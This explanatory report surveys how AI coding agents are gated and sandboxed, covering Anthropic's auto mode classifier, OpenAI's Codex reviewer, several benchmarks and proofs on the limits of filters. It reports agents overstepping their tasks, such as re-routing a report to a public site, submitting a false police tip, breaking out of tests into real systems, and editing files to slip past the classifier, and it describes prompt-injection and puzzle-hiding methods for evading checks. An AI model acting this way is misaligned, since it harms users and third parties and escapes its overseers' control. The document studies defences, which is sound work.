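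1. The model gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the answer is to allow the action, the action runs.
2. If the answer is to block it, the model receives the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides. Only the final instruction has changed, so the model can reuse most of its earlier computation.

The model is instructed to check the action against a list of things to block, then a list of exceptions, and then what the user asked for. In March, the default block list had more than twenty entries, including destroying data irreversibly, sending it outside the organisation, switching off logs and skipping a review on shared systems. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user approves it. For example, the question "can we fix this?" does not authorise a repair.

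In March, the default rules blocked an agent from sending code straight to a project's main branch, but according to Anthropic's current documentation, auto mode now allows this within the repository where the user is working. Anthropic also now gives the classifier more context, such as the repository's current state before a command that could discard unsaved work.

### The two stages' error rates

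Anthropic tested the March version on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its employees, on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overstepping missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
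| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage examines only the actions that the first has flagged, so it can release actions but can't block any others. It can reduce false positives but not misses, which may increase. By these figures, the second stage released about 95% of the false alarms and about 11% of the overstepping actions that the first stage had caught. This trade-off is worthwhile if false alarms are much more common than correct ones, as they presumably are in ordinary work.

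The 17% is about nine of 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but given too much weight to apparent consent. A user who tells the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The company considers auto mode a large improvement on having no checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. It still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

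### What a denied agent does next

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent is told why and instructed to look for a safer way to do the task, not a way around the block. The user's session continues, which matters in long tasks because even a false positive rate of 0.4% would wrongly block about two in every 500 actions. If each wrongful block ended the session, few long tasks would finish.

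Anthropic reports that an agent used inside the company failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the second attempt and asked the user what to do.

After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, Anthropic's software stops relying on the classifier and asks a person to approve actions. If nobody is available, as when the agent runs inside an automated script, the software ends the process. These limits guard against an agent that keeps trying variations of an action until the classifier mistakenly allows one.

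### The study of 1,053 testers

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with human approval. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were joining a coding study but were not told which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that had no effect if approved.

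The testers refused 143 commands (13.6%). The classifier checked the same set and blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that the classifier would have allowed, so 110 commands, about one in ten, got past both.

Early in a session, people refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. People who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused about 5%. Approval fatigue could explain the difference, but each person saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

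The study has other limits. Anthropic paid for it and sells the product that came out ahead. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake could not harm their own files. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the result doesn't show how either side would handle a doubtful one. The comparison also lacks a false positive rate, and a gate that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that these flaws are unlikely to explain all of it.

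Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Two outside firms ran further tests for Anthropic. The AI safety firm Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real programming sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's three newest models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of the gate's effect, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average when the same models ran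 without it. The effect was easier to measure on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where an automatic reviewer cut the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI built that reviewer for Codex, its programming agent. Codex works inside a sandbox, and most of its actions need no approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the requests that go to the reviewer, such as running a command outside the sandbox, editing a file outside the allowed folders or opening a new website in a browser.

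The reviewer is a separate agent that receives the user's messages and the main agent's visible updates, actions and action results, but not the main agent's private reasoning. It can also run its own read-only checks, though it rarely does. Anthropic's classifier doesn't receive the updates or the results.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how the sandbox and the reviewer divide the work with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer examined the other 720, approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted someone 720 times. These figures show how much work the reviewer saves, but not how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

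To measure recall, the share of harmful cases that the reviewer denied, the researchers used mostly synthetic test cases, because real traffic contains few dangerous actions. The reviewer denied 90.3% of cases in which the agent overstepped and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal passwords or upload data. Recall on prompt injections fell to 90.2% when the set included destructive deletions and data tampering, though the researchers often agreed with the reviewer's assessment that the cases it allowed were not serious. On a harder set, recall was 96.1%, but a session counted as caught if the reviewer denied any one of its actions.

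Codex treats a denied agent much as Claude Code does. It ends the current turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. A user can approve a denied action, but OpenAI limits the approval to one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer may still refuse it.

Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee. In red-teaming, they found cases where someone could mislead it into approving a command. They also don't expect it to stop a model that hides its intentions, which could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

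### AmPermBench

The first independent test of auto mode gave a much worse result. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote AmPermBench, a set of 128 tasks in which the user's goal is clear but the limits of the task are not. The tasks involve cancelling jobs, restarting services, deleting old files and removing branches of code. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my" jobs on a system where colleagues run similar ones. An answer key defines which items the agent may act on.

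The agents took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode failed to stop 81% of those that went beyond what the answer key allowed. Of the 253 actions, 36.8% never reached the classifier because the agents made them by editing files inside the project. These edits were most common when an agent was supposed to delete old files but the usual command was missing, so it changed the records directly. The miss rate for these tasks was 92.9%.

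The exemption for project files is based on the idea that edits are easy to review and reverse. That is reasonable for source code, but some files control a running system, and editing one of them can have the same effect as running a command.

The exemption explains only part of the result. Among the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it approved 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. By these figures, about 36 of every 100 unauthorised actions bypassed the classifier, and it approved about 45 of the other 64.

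### Rules that nobody stated

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on Qwen Code, a similar agent. They counted only actions that reached each product's checker.

| Product | Unauthorised actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
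| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the three was significantly more likely to block an unauthorised action than an authorised one, so there was no good evidence that they could tell the two apart.

The tasks were largely the reason. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files belonging to a range of tickets. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership. A careful human reviewer with the same information might also have approved the action, or might have asked the user first.

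Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete and in which part of the system, and resubmitted the recorded actions. Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, Codex's from 92% to between 20% and 26%, and Qwen Code's from 80% to 20%. (Claude Code's starting figure differs from the table because its classifier can give different results for the same input.) False positives also fell, to 2% or 3%. When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none of them proposed an unauthorised action.

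With a more capable model as the checker, Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more unauthorised actions. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage and the software treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Some errors remained even with clear limits. Codex's reviewer rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run, it rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and medium-risk but approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible.

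The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct. Real users would have to know the limits in advance and remember to state them. An organisation could write some limits into a standing policy, and an agent could ask when a request is unclear.

### Harm inside the code that a command runs

Even when a request is clear, the command may also not show what it will do. In August the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote on his blog that he accepted Anthropic's case against constant human approval but wanted independent confirmation of its claims about prompt injection. He described a project whose instructions tell the agent to fetch files with an outside software package before testing the code. The command would look ordinary even if the package were malicious, and he could not see how auto mode would stop it.

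Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *Shall We Approve?*. Programmers often run a short command that triggers a longer script stored in the project. A command to clear out old build files may delete only those files in one project, but in another it may delete the source code. A gate that receives only the command cannot tell these cases apart.

Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file, and paired each with a harmless version that uses the same request and command. In auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The researchers then replaced auto mode's classifier with their own gate, Caper. Caper first runs the command in a sealed copy of the workspace with no network access, and software records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. A language model compares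 this record with the user's request, and the system either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. With Caper, 6.9% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and Caper blocked 2% of the harmless versions.

On a broader set of 682 tasks, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode and 10% with Caper in its place. An agent without any gate caused harm in 19.7%, but it ran in different software, so that figure is less comparable. The tests also used a small OpenAI model as auto mode's classifier instead of one of Anthropic's, so they are better evidence of what a gate can detect from a command's text than of exactly how well auto mode performs.

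Caper's report and trial run raised the reviewer's cost only slightly, from $0.017 to $0.019 per task. But a trial run works only for effects that the software can reverse. It can restore a deleted file but can't unsend an email, so Caper cuts off the network during the trial. A malicious program might also detect the trial and avoid doing harm until it ends.

### Unneeded actions that a gate would allow

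All these tests depend on what the agent happens to try, so a gate can look good because the agent is well behaved. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by presenting a gate with actions that a task doesn't need and recording which ones it would allow. In one task, the agent has to read a landlord's notice and raise the monthly rent payment. It doesn't need to check the account balance, let alone redirect another payment to a stranger.

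Each unneeded action *c* has a weight *w*(*c*) of 1, 3, 9 or 27, depending on whether anyone can undo it and whether it affects other people or their money. The score, which they call leakage, is

leakage = (sum of *w*(*c*) over the unneeded actions allowed) / (sum of *w*(*c*) over all unneeded actions offered)

A gate that allows everything scores 1, and one that blocks everything scores 0. Auto mode scored 0.30, while the four research systems in the main comparison scored between 0.08 and 0.13. But auto mode refused only 1.3% to 2.5% of legitimate actions, compared with 5% to 40% for the others on the same actions. Auto mode lowered the agent's task completion rate from 92.4% to 89%.

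These results fit auto mode's purpose, which is to block dangerous actions rather than every unnecessary one. But auto mode would have allowed the actions needed for 74 of the 581 attacks in the test, leaving only the agent's own resistance to protect the user.

### Why the published miss rates differ

The miss rates for automatic gates run from under 10% to over 90%:

| Source | Harmful actions in the test | Missed |
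|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 real actions that an employee had denied or someone had flagged later | 17% |
| Anthropic, August | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, Codex | Synthetic cases of overstepping | 9.7% |
| Ji and colleagues, Claude Code | All unauthorised actions in ambiguous tasks | 81% |
| Ji and colleagues, Claude Code | The same, without the edits that bypassed the classifier | 70.3% |
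| Yang and colleagues, Codex | 84 unauthorised actions in ambiguous tasks | 93% |
| Yang and colleagues, Codex | The same 84 actions, with the limits stated | 20–26% |

Much of the spread in results comes from the choice of cases. Anthropic's tests used obviously dangerous commands. In Yang and colleagues' rerun of AmPermBench, most of the forbidden actions broke only unstated rules. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their 81% and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload and don't consider the two figures contradictory.

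The error rate also depends on which actions are counted. A company measuring how good the classifier is can leave out actions that never reached it, but a user who wants to know how often a harmful action will get through has to count them. Wu and colleagues' 14.8% is a share of all tasks, including those in which the agent never tried anything harmful, so it isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 17%. The rate without a gate was 19.7%, so the gate left about three-quarters of the harm in place.

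The higher figures are a poor guide to everyday use because Ji and colleagues made every task ambiguous on purpose. Anthropic's 17% better reflects ordinary work, but its 52 cases include only actions that somebody noticed, so they would leave out an agent deleting a colleague's file if nobody realised.

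## Limiting what an agent can reach

A permission gate can only stop the harmful actions it detects, and even good gates miss some. Engineers can instead assume that an agent will sooner or later do something harmful and limit in advance how much damage it could do. Anthropic's engineers call this possible damage the "blast radius". They note that better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the possible damage grows as agents become more capable and people give them more access.

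An agent that can open only one project folder may damage the files in that folder, but it can't read payroll records stored elsewhere. Whoever sets this limit has to know in advance what the agent's work requires, but doesn't have to predict its commands or work out what the user meant.

### How the limits work

Most of these limits use ordinary security software, much of it older than AI agents.

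A process sandbox is a set of restrictions, enforced by the operating system, on which files and network connections a running program can open. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that Claude Code's sandbox also covers every script and program that a command starts. So even if a gate approves a command that triggers a destructive script, as in Wu and colleagues' tests, the operating system will stop the script from changing files outside the permitted folders.

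A virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system and files, is a stronger barrier. Programs inside it can open only the folders on the real computer that the user has shared. File permissions then determine whether the agent may read, change or delete the contents of those folders.

Rules on outgoing traffic limit where data can go. The agent's connections pass through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that compares each destination with a list. OpenAI (2026) describes a policy for its own use of Codex that allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Codex also reads copies of web pages that OpenAI has stored, so it can look something up without connecting to the site.

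Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both file and network limits. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out any secret it can read. Without file limits, it could change the files that keep it in the sandbox and so regain network access.

Engineers can also keep passwords and access keys out of the agent's environment. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, the sandbox holds only a restricted credential. To upload code, the agent sends its request to a proxy, which checks that the code is going to the permitted branch, adds the real credential and forwards the request. An agent that misunderstood an instruction to "clean up old branches" could not change any other branch through the proxy.

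### When the user has been deceived

A limit on what an agent can reach works the same way whatever causes the harm. Suppose a computer holds the key to a company's cloud account. A hostile user could ask the agent for the key, a web page could contain hidden instructions to send it to an outsider, or the agent could try to use it to finish a task without being told to. A classifier would need different evidence to recognise each case. If the agent can't reach the key, it can't leak or use it in any of them.

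Judging intent is especially difficult when an attacker deceives the user. In a controlled exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send login credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. A check that compared the action with the user's request would have allowed the transfer, because the instruction came from the user. A rule against connecting to unknown addresses would have blocked it.

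A limit constrains a hostile user only if that user can't remove it. Someone who runs an agent on their own computer can usually switch off its sandbox. OpenAI therefore lets administrators set requirements for Codex that employees can't override.

### Three products, three designs

In May 2026 Anthropic described how it limits what its three main agent products can reach. It based its choice of barriers partly on how well the typical user could judge an agent's commands.

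| Product | Where the agent's code runs | What a failure could damage |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, a chat service | A temporary container (an isolated environment for running programs) on Anthropic's servers | Nothing on the user's computer; the main risk is to Anthropic's systems and other customers |
| Claude Code, for programmers | A sandbox on the user's computer that can read files, write only in the project folder and use the network only with permission | Mainly the project folder |
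| Cowork, for office work | A virtual machine on the user's computer | The folders the user shares and any services the user connects |

Programmers can usually understand a command, so Claude Code may ask the user for permission to go beyond its sandbox. Anthropic doesn't expect office workers to assess commands. In Cowork's first version, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, and no part of the software could grant an exception.

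In that version, Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the part of the agent that plans and talks to the user out of the virtual machine, but the code that the agent executes still runs inside it. The company says this had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still limits which files and connections that code can use.

Sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. Someone who used to answer 100 prompts would now answer 16, and might read them more carefully. But the figure doesn't measure how often the sandbox stopped something dangerous, or how often an agent did damage within the permitted folder.

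Some of the failures came from software that Anthropic built around standard components. Researchers reported three flaws that let a downloaded project run its own code before Claude Code asked the user whether to trust it. The virtual machines and other established barriers held, but a proxy that Anthropic wrote itself failed.

### What an approved destination permits

The proxy in Cowork had a list of approved destinations that included Anthropic's own servers, because the product can't work without them. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a user's file could make the agent upload other files to the attacker's account on those servers. The proxy let the data through because the destination was on its list.

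Anthropic now suggests treating each entry on the list of allowed destinations as a "capability grant", meaning permission to use every function available there. It had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. An administrator who allows a code-sharing site so that an agent can download software may also be allowing it to publish the company's files there. Reviewing an entry therefore means considering what someone could do with the site as well as who runs it.

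Anthropic fixed the problem with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the credential issued to that virtual machine. The company put the proxy on the user's computer because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those sent by any other customer's software.

### Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything

Some agents have to read strangers' messages and also send email or make payments. Blocking their connections would make them useless. An alternative is to decide which steps the agent will take before it reads anything an attacker could have written. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, works this way. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal to extend it, describes the process:

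1. A language model receives only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python.
2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, carries out the plan and makes every call to tools such as email.
3. When the plan needs a fact from an untrusted document, a second language model extracts it. This model can't use tools or send instructions to the first.
4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its source and with who may read it. Before every tool call, it applies rules written in code to these labels and allows or denies the call.

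Suppose a user asks an agent to send a contract to the address given in some meeting notes. An attacker who has edited the notes can't add a step that deletes files, because the plan already exists. The attacker could still replace the address, but the label shows that it came from the notes, and a rule can forbid sending the contract to anyone who isn't already allowed to read it. Simon Willison's earlier idea of separating the planning model from the reading model would have prevented the extra step but not the false address.

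*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, with "comparable task performance". *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same system lowered task completion by several percentage points and used 2.8 times as many tokens. Both descriptions can be accurate. A company may accept a few more failed tasks from an agent that handles payments, but not from one that only summarises news.

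The design also handles open-ended requests poorly. If a user asks the agent to do whatever is on a colleague's to-do list, nobody can write the full plan before the agent has read the list. Because CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, the deceived employee's prompt would have produced a plan that included the theft. Only a rule about who may read the credentials could have stopped the theft.

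### Taking evaluations off the internet

Anthropic turned to a simple limit in October 2026, after its models took unwanted actions on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of behaviour: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, reaching data that required a fee or an access token, and getting around limits in Claude's own tool for fetching web pages. The company considered the real-world impact minimal.

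On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police web form. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to a passage of Anthropic's report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The tip went no further because the police system flagged it as spam, so a check at the point of use caught what the developer's instructions had missed.

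Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. That was 81 days after the tip, including the time before Anthropic noticed the incident and the time it then took to report it. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic then cut internet access for all its internal evaluations, as Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) also reports. Bot Mutiny quotes the company as saying that access will stay off until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". Cutting access also blocks online actions that a list of forbidden actions would miss. However, Anthropic can't use these evaluations to observe its models on the live web, where many customers use them.

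The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has made a similar change, and internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

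A limit also has to be in force. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. An outside partner had built the test environment, and a configuration error had left it connected. The models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is normal in such tests, so those safeguards couldn't make up for the missing barrier. One incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. To guard against this kind of mistake in their own experiments, Davidovich and colleagues used software that tests every restriction before a run and blocks the run if one is missing.

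Even a correctly configured barrier can contain an unknown flaw. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had exploited such a flaw to escape an isolated test environment and had then broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### What the limits cost

Davidovich and colleagues measured how much useful work such limits prevent by giving 12 coding agents 89 tasks under three levels of restriction. The first gave the agents full control of the computer, and the second removed their administrator rights. The third also limited network access to a short list of destinations and made most of the file system read-only.

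Every agent did worse at the strictest level. The share of successful attempts fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by between 16% and 167%. Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible because they required something the rules prohibited. For another 32, the benchmark's own solution no longer worked, and the researchers had to find a different one.

Removing administrator rights, the mildest restriction, caused most of the loss for at least one agent. GPT-5.6 Luna, running in Codex, succeeded in 71.9% of attempts with full control, 56.6% without administrator rights and 53.9% under all the limits. The benchmark was designed for agents with free use of the machine, so the loss may be smaller in ordinary programming. The researchers didn't tell the agents about the limits, so the agents discovered them through error messages. The additional failures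 were mostly wrong answers or attempts that ran out of time. Telling an agent what it can't do might save some wasted effort.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, measured security and usefulness together. They planted misleading instructions and malicious files in programming tasks, then ran the tasks with individual protections switched on and off in up to six coding agents. The changes are in percentage points:

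| Protection | Successful attack effects | Legitimate requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked or restricted network access | −56.3 | −24.5 |
| Read-only mode | −7.5 | −34.0 |
| File access limited to permitted locations | −48.1 | +0.3 |
| Only approved commands | −48.1 | −1.5 |

Network limits reduced attack success from 57.1% to 0.8%, but they also lowered usefulness by 24.5 points. Almost all of that loss came from steps that needed a connection, while checks on code that ran locally gave nearly the same results as before. Only two tasks tested network limits, and both legitimately needed the network, so the size of the loss can't be generalized to other tasks. Limiting file access worked much better because the agents could do their legitimate work within the permitted locations.

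Somebody also has to set up these protections. Zhu and colleagues searched 40 coding agents for ten security mechanisms, including some that only record or filter. They confirmed 205 instances, 109 of which were off until the user enabled them. An organisation that enables them has to decide which folders and websites each job needs, and revise the list when the work changes.

Isolation can also interfere with a company's other defences. Many employers install endpoint detection software, which watches for suspicious activity on staff computers. On a computer running Cowork, this software can detect the virtual machine but can't inspect what happens inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that they don't replace live monitoring. OpenAI combines endpoint alerts with Codex's own logs, which record the user's request, the approval decisions and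 the connections that the proxy allowed or blocked. Its security team can use these records to investigate what an agent did and why.

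## Which stage can tell harm from legitimate use

The arguments for each placement differ first on who has enough information to recognise harm. Limits on what an agent can access need little of this information, but most other checks depend on it.

A check can use three kinds of information: the item itself (the text, picture or command), the history of the sender or account, and the item's purpose or consequence. The third kind includes facts such as whether an invoice is genuine or who owns a file.

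| Channel and stage | The item | History | Purpose or consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post: generation | The request and the result | Earlier conversations, if the operator keeps them | Only what the user states |
| Post: distribution | The post, unless encryption hides it | The account's age, past posts and reports against it | How far the post spreads, and complaints from people it shows |
| Post: point of use | The post | Whatever the reader knows about the account | Sometimes first-hand knowledge, such as whether the person shown consented |
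| Email: generation | The request and the draft, often without the attachment or linked page | Earlier conversations, if the operator keeps them | Only what the user states |
| Email: distribution | The message, links and attachments | The sender's domain, volume and similar mail to others | Recipients' reports, after delivery |
| Email: point of use | The message | Past dealings with the supposed sender | Whether the firm owes the money |
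| Agent's action: generation | The command and everything the agent has read | The session so far | The user's request, but often not who else relies on a file |
| Agent's action: distribution | The command | Earlier commands in the session | The user's request, and the likely effect if the gate can look it up |
| Agent's action: point of use | The command as it arrives | The agent account's permissions and past requests | Who owns the file, but not what the user asked for |

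Nearly every stage has the item, but no stage has everything about its purpose and consequences.

### What a filter can't work out from the output

Even with the complete item, a filter may be unable to determine whether it is harmful. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether any given program ever stops. A filter that could always work out from a program's code whether running it would do harm would provide such a method. Someone could take any program and write a new one that simulates it and, if the simulation finishes, deletes the user's files. The new program is harmful only if the original stops, so the filter's result for the new program would show whether the original stops.

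Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, apply Rice's theorem, a broader version of this result, to code written by language models. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited time and memory.

Their main proof does cover outputs of limited length. It treats a coded copy of a forbidden text as equally harmful if the reader can decode it:

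1. Suppose a filter permits some outputs and forbids others.
2. For any permitted output *y*, there is some reversible code *g* that turns a forbidden text *x* into *y*, so that *y* = *g*(*x*).
3. The filter receives only *y* and has no record of which codes the user can reverse. To be safe, it would have to forbid *y* as well.
4. The same is true of every permitted output, so a consistent filter must permit everything or nothing.

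The proof assumes that the model can apply any such code accurately, that the user may know any code, and that the filter has only the output. Anthropic's exchange classifier judges each answer together with the request, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

Harmless pieces can also combine into something harmful. Glukhov and colleagues cite a scenario from Isaac Asimov's fiction in which several robots poison a person through actions that each seem innocent. A user could likewise request the parts of a harmful project in separate conversations, and a filter could classify each answer correctly without preventing the harm. However, the user has to know which parts to request and how they fit together, and a model that supplies only trivial parts gives such a user no help.

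### Filters weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider filters on requests that do much less computing than the model they guard. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which lets someone seal a message quickly but makes everyone else spend a set amount of computing time to open it. In a standard version, opening the message requires the value of

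*f*(*n*, *r*) = *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

where *n* is the product of two large secret prime numbers, *r* is a random number, and "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. Cryptographers believe that anyone else must perform *t* squarings one after another, and that extra computers can't speed this up.

Ball and colleagues show that an attacker could hide a harmful request in a puzzle that takes time to solve and make the result look like an ordinary prompt. A model with enough time could solve the puzzle, but a much faster filter could not distinguish the disguised request from an innocent prompt. This difference in computing time is realistic. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) notes that filters have to decide quickly and with little computation, while a model may reason at length.

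The model in the proof is less realistic, because Ball and colleagues designed it to look for hidden requests and obey them. They acknowledge that this behaviour may be contrived. The proof shows that no fast filter can protect every possible model, but it doesn't show how well a filter can protect a particular one. It also assumes that the filter can't use the model's internal calculations, which the probe in Anthropic's newer classifier system does use.

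Ball and colleagues prove that an output filter can fail to recognise harm even if it runs for longer than the model, because doing so would require solving a puzzle that takes the filter far too long. The proof is again artificial, but the consequences of some real texts are also hard to foresee. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain clients.

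### Rules that a check can enforce exactly

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce any text, a perfect filter exists only when some algorithm can always decide whether a text breaks the rule. A ban on listed phrases meets this condition. So does a ban on harmful programs if every program finishes within a known number of steps, because the checker can run each one and observe what it does. If outputs have a maximum length, a perfect filter always exists in principle because the number of possible outputs is finite, but there may be no practical way to build it.

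Actions can be easier to control than text. A monitor that can observe and stop every action can perfectly enforce a ban on named actions, such as a sandbox rule against deleting files, even if nobody could predict from the program's code that it would attempt them. This doesn't help when the harm is in the content of a message, because sending a message is an ordinary action.

Developers can also limit what a model may output. Glukhov and colleagues describe an email assistant that can only fill in approved templates, such as one for reporting that a sender requests a meeting on a certain date. The developer can examine every template in advance, but the assistant can't write anything else.

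None of these proofs shows how often filters fail in practice. Amer and colleagues show that for any pattern of ordinary use, some filter would block every forbidden output and almost none of the permitted ones, though there may be no general method for finding it. A low average error rate is also little comfort when attackers choose their requests. Let α be the share of uses that come from attackers, σ the chance that an attacker gets a harmful output past the filter, and λ the smallest loss that such an output causes. The expected loss per use is then at least

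α × σ × λ

If one use in a million comes from an attacker who succeeds 10% of the time, and each success causes $10 million of damage, the expected loss is $1 per use of the model, however well the filter handles all other uses.

### The same action with and without permission

In everyday work, a checker is more likely to lack a fact it needs than to lack computing power. Several research teams examined this in late 2026 by testing whether AI systems can tell authorised actions from unauthorised ones.

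In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave automatic reviewers all the relevant evidence. Each of the 50 scenarios contains one operation with four sets of evidence, two that permit it and two that don't. For example, an employee's refund is legitimate while a delegation is active but not after somebody revokes it. Three security experts independently labelled the 200 cases, and all three agreed on 186.

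The researchers tested eight reviewers on 160 of these cases, half of them forbidden. Qwen3.5-27B, a general model, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard made no mistakes. Qwen3Guard, which screens for harmful content, approved all 80 authorised actions but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. A content filter has little to detect in a refund request because nothing in the wording is dangerous.

Jing and colleagues then tested three of the reviewers on 1,215 requests from public examples for two access-control systems, whose software determines the correct answer. Qwen3.5-27B was right 99.1% of the time and wrongly approved one of the 448 forbidden requests, letting a user view a folder because he owned a document inside it. Safeguard was right 84.2% of the time and wrongly denied 174 of the 767 authorised requests. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B was right 69.4% of the time and approved 261 of the forbidden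 requests.

A reviewer can block an action without recognising a problem. When the researchers asked Qwen3.5-9B for a structured answer with its findings and evidence, the software could not use 117 to 124 of its 160 answers. Each unusable answer blocked the action, so a simple count of blocked actions would have overstated how well the reviewer recognised problems.

*DeputyBench* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) gives agents the harder job of finding the evidence themselves. In one task, an agent has to pay an invoice to a new recipient. Company policy requires the agent to confirm that somebody has verified the recipient before it opens the confidential bank details. Each task has two versions, nearly always with identical requests, and only the company's records show which version permits the action. When the requests are identical, a filter that receives only the request must give the same answer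 to both, so it can't get both right. Random guessing would get both versions right in only a quarter of the pairs.

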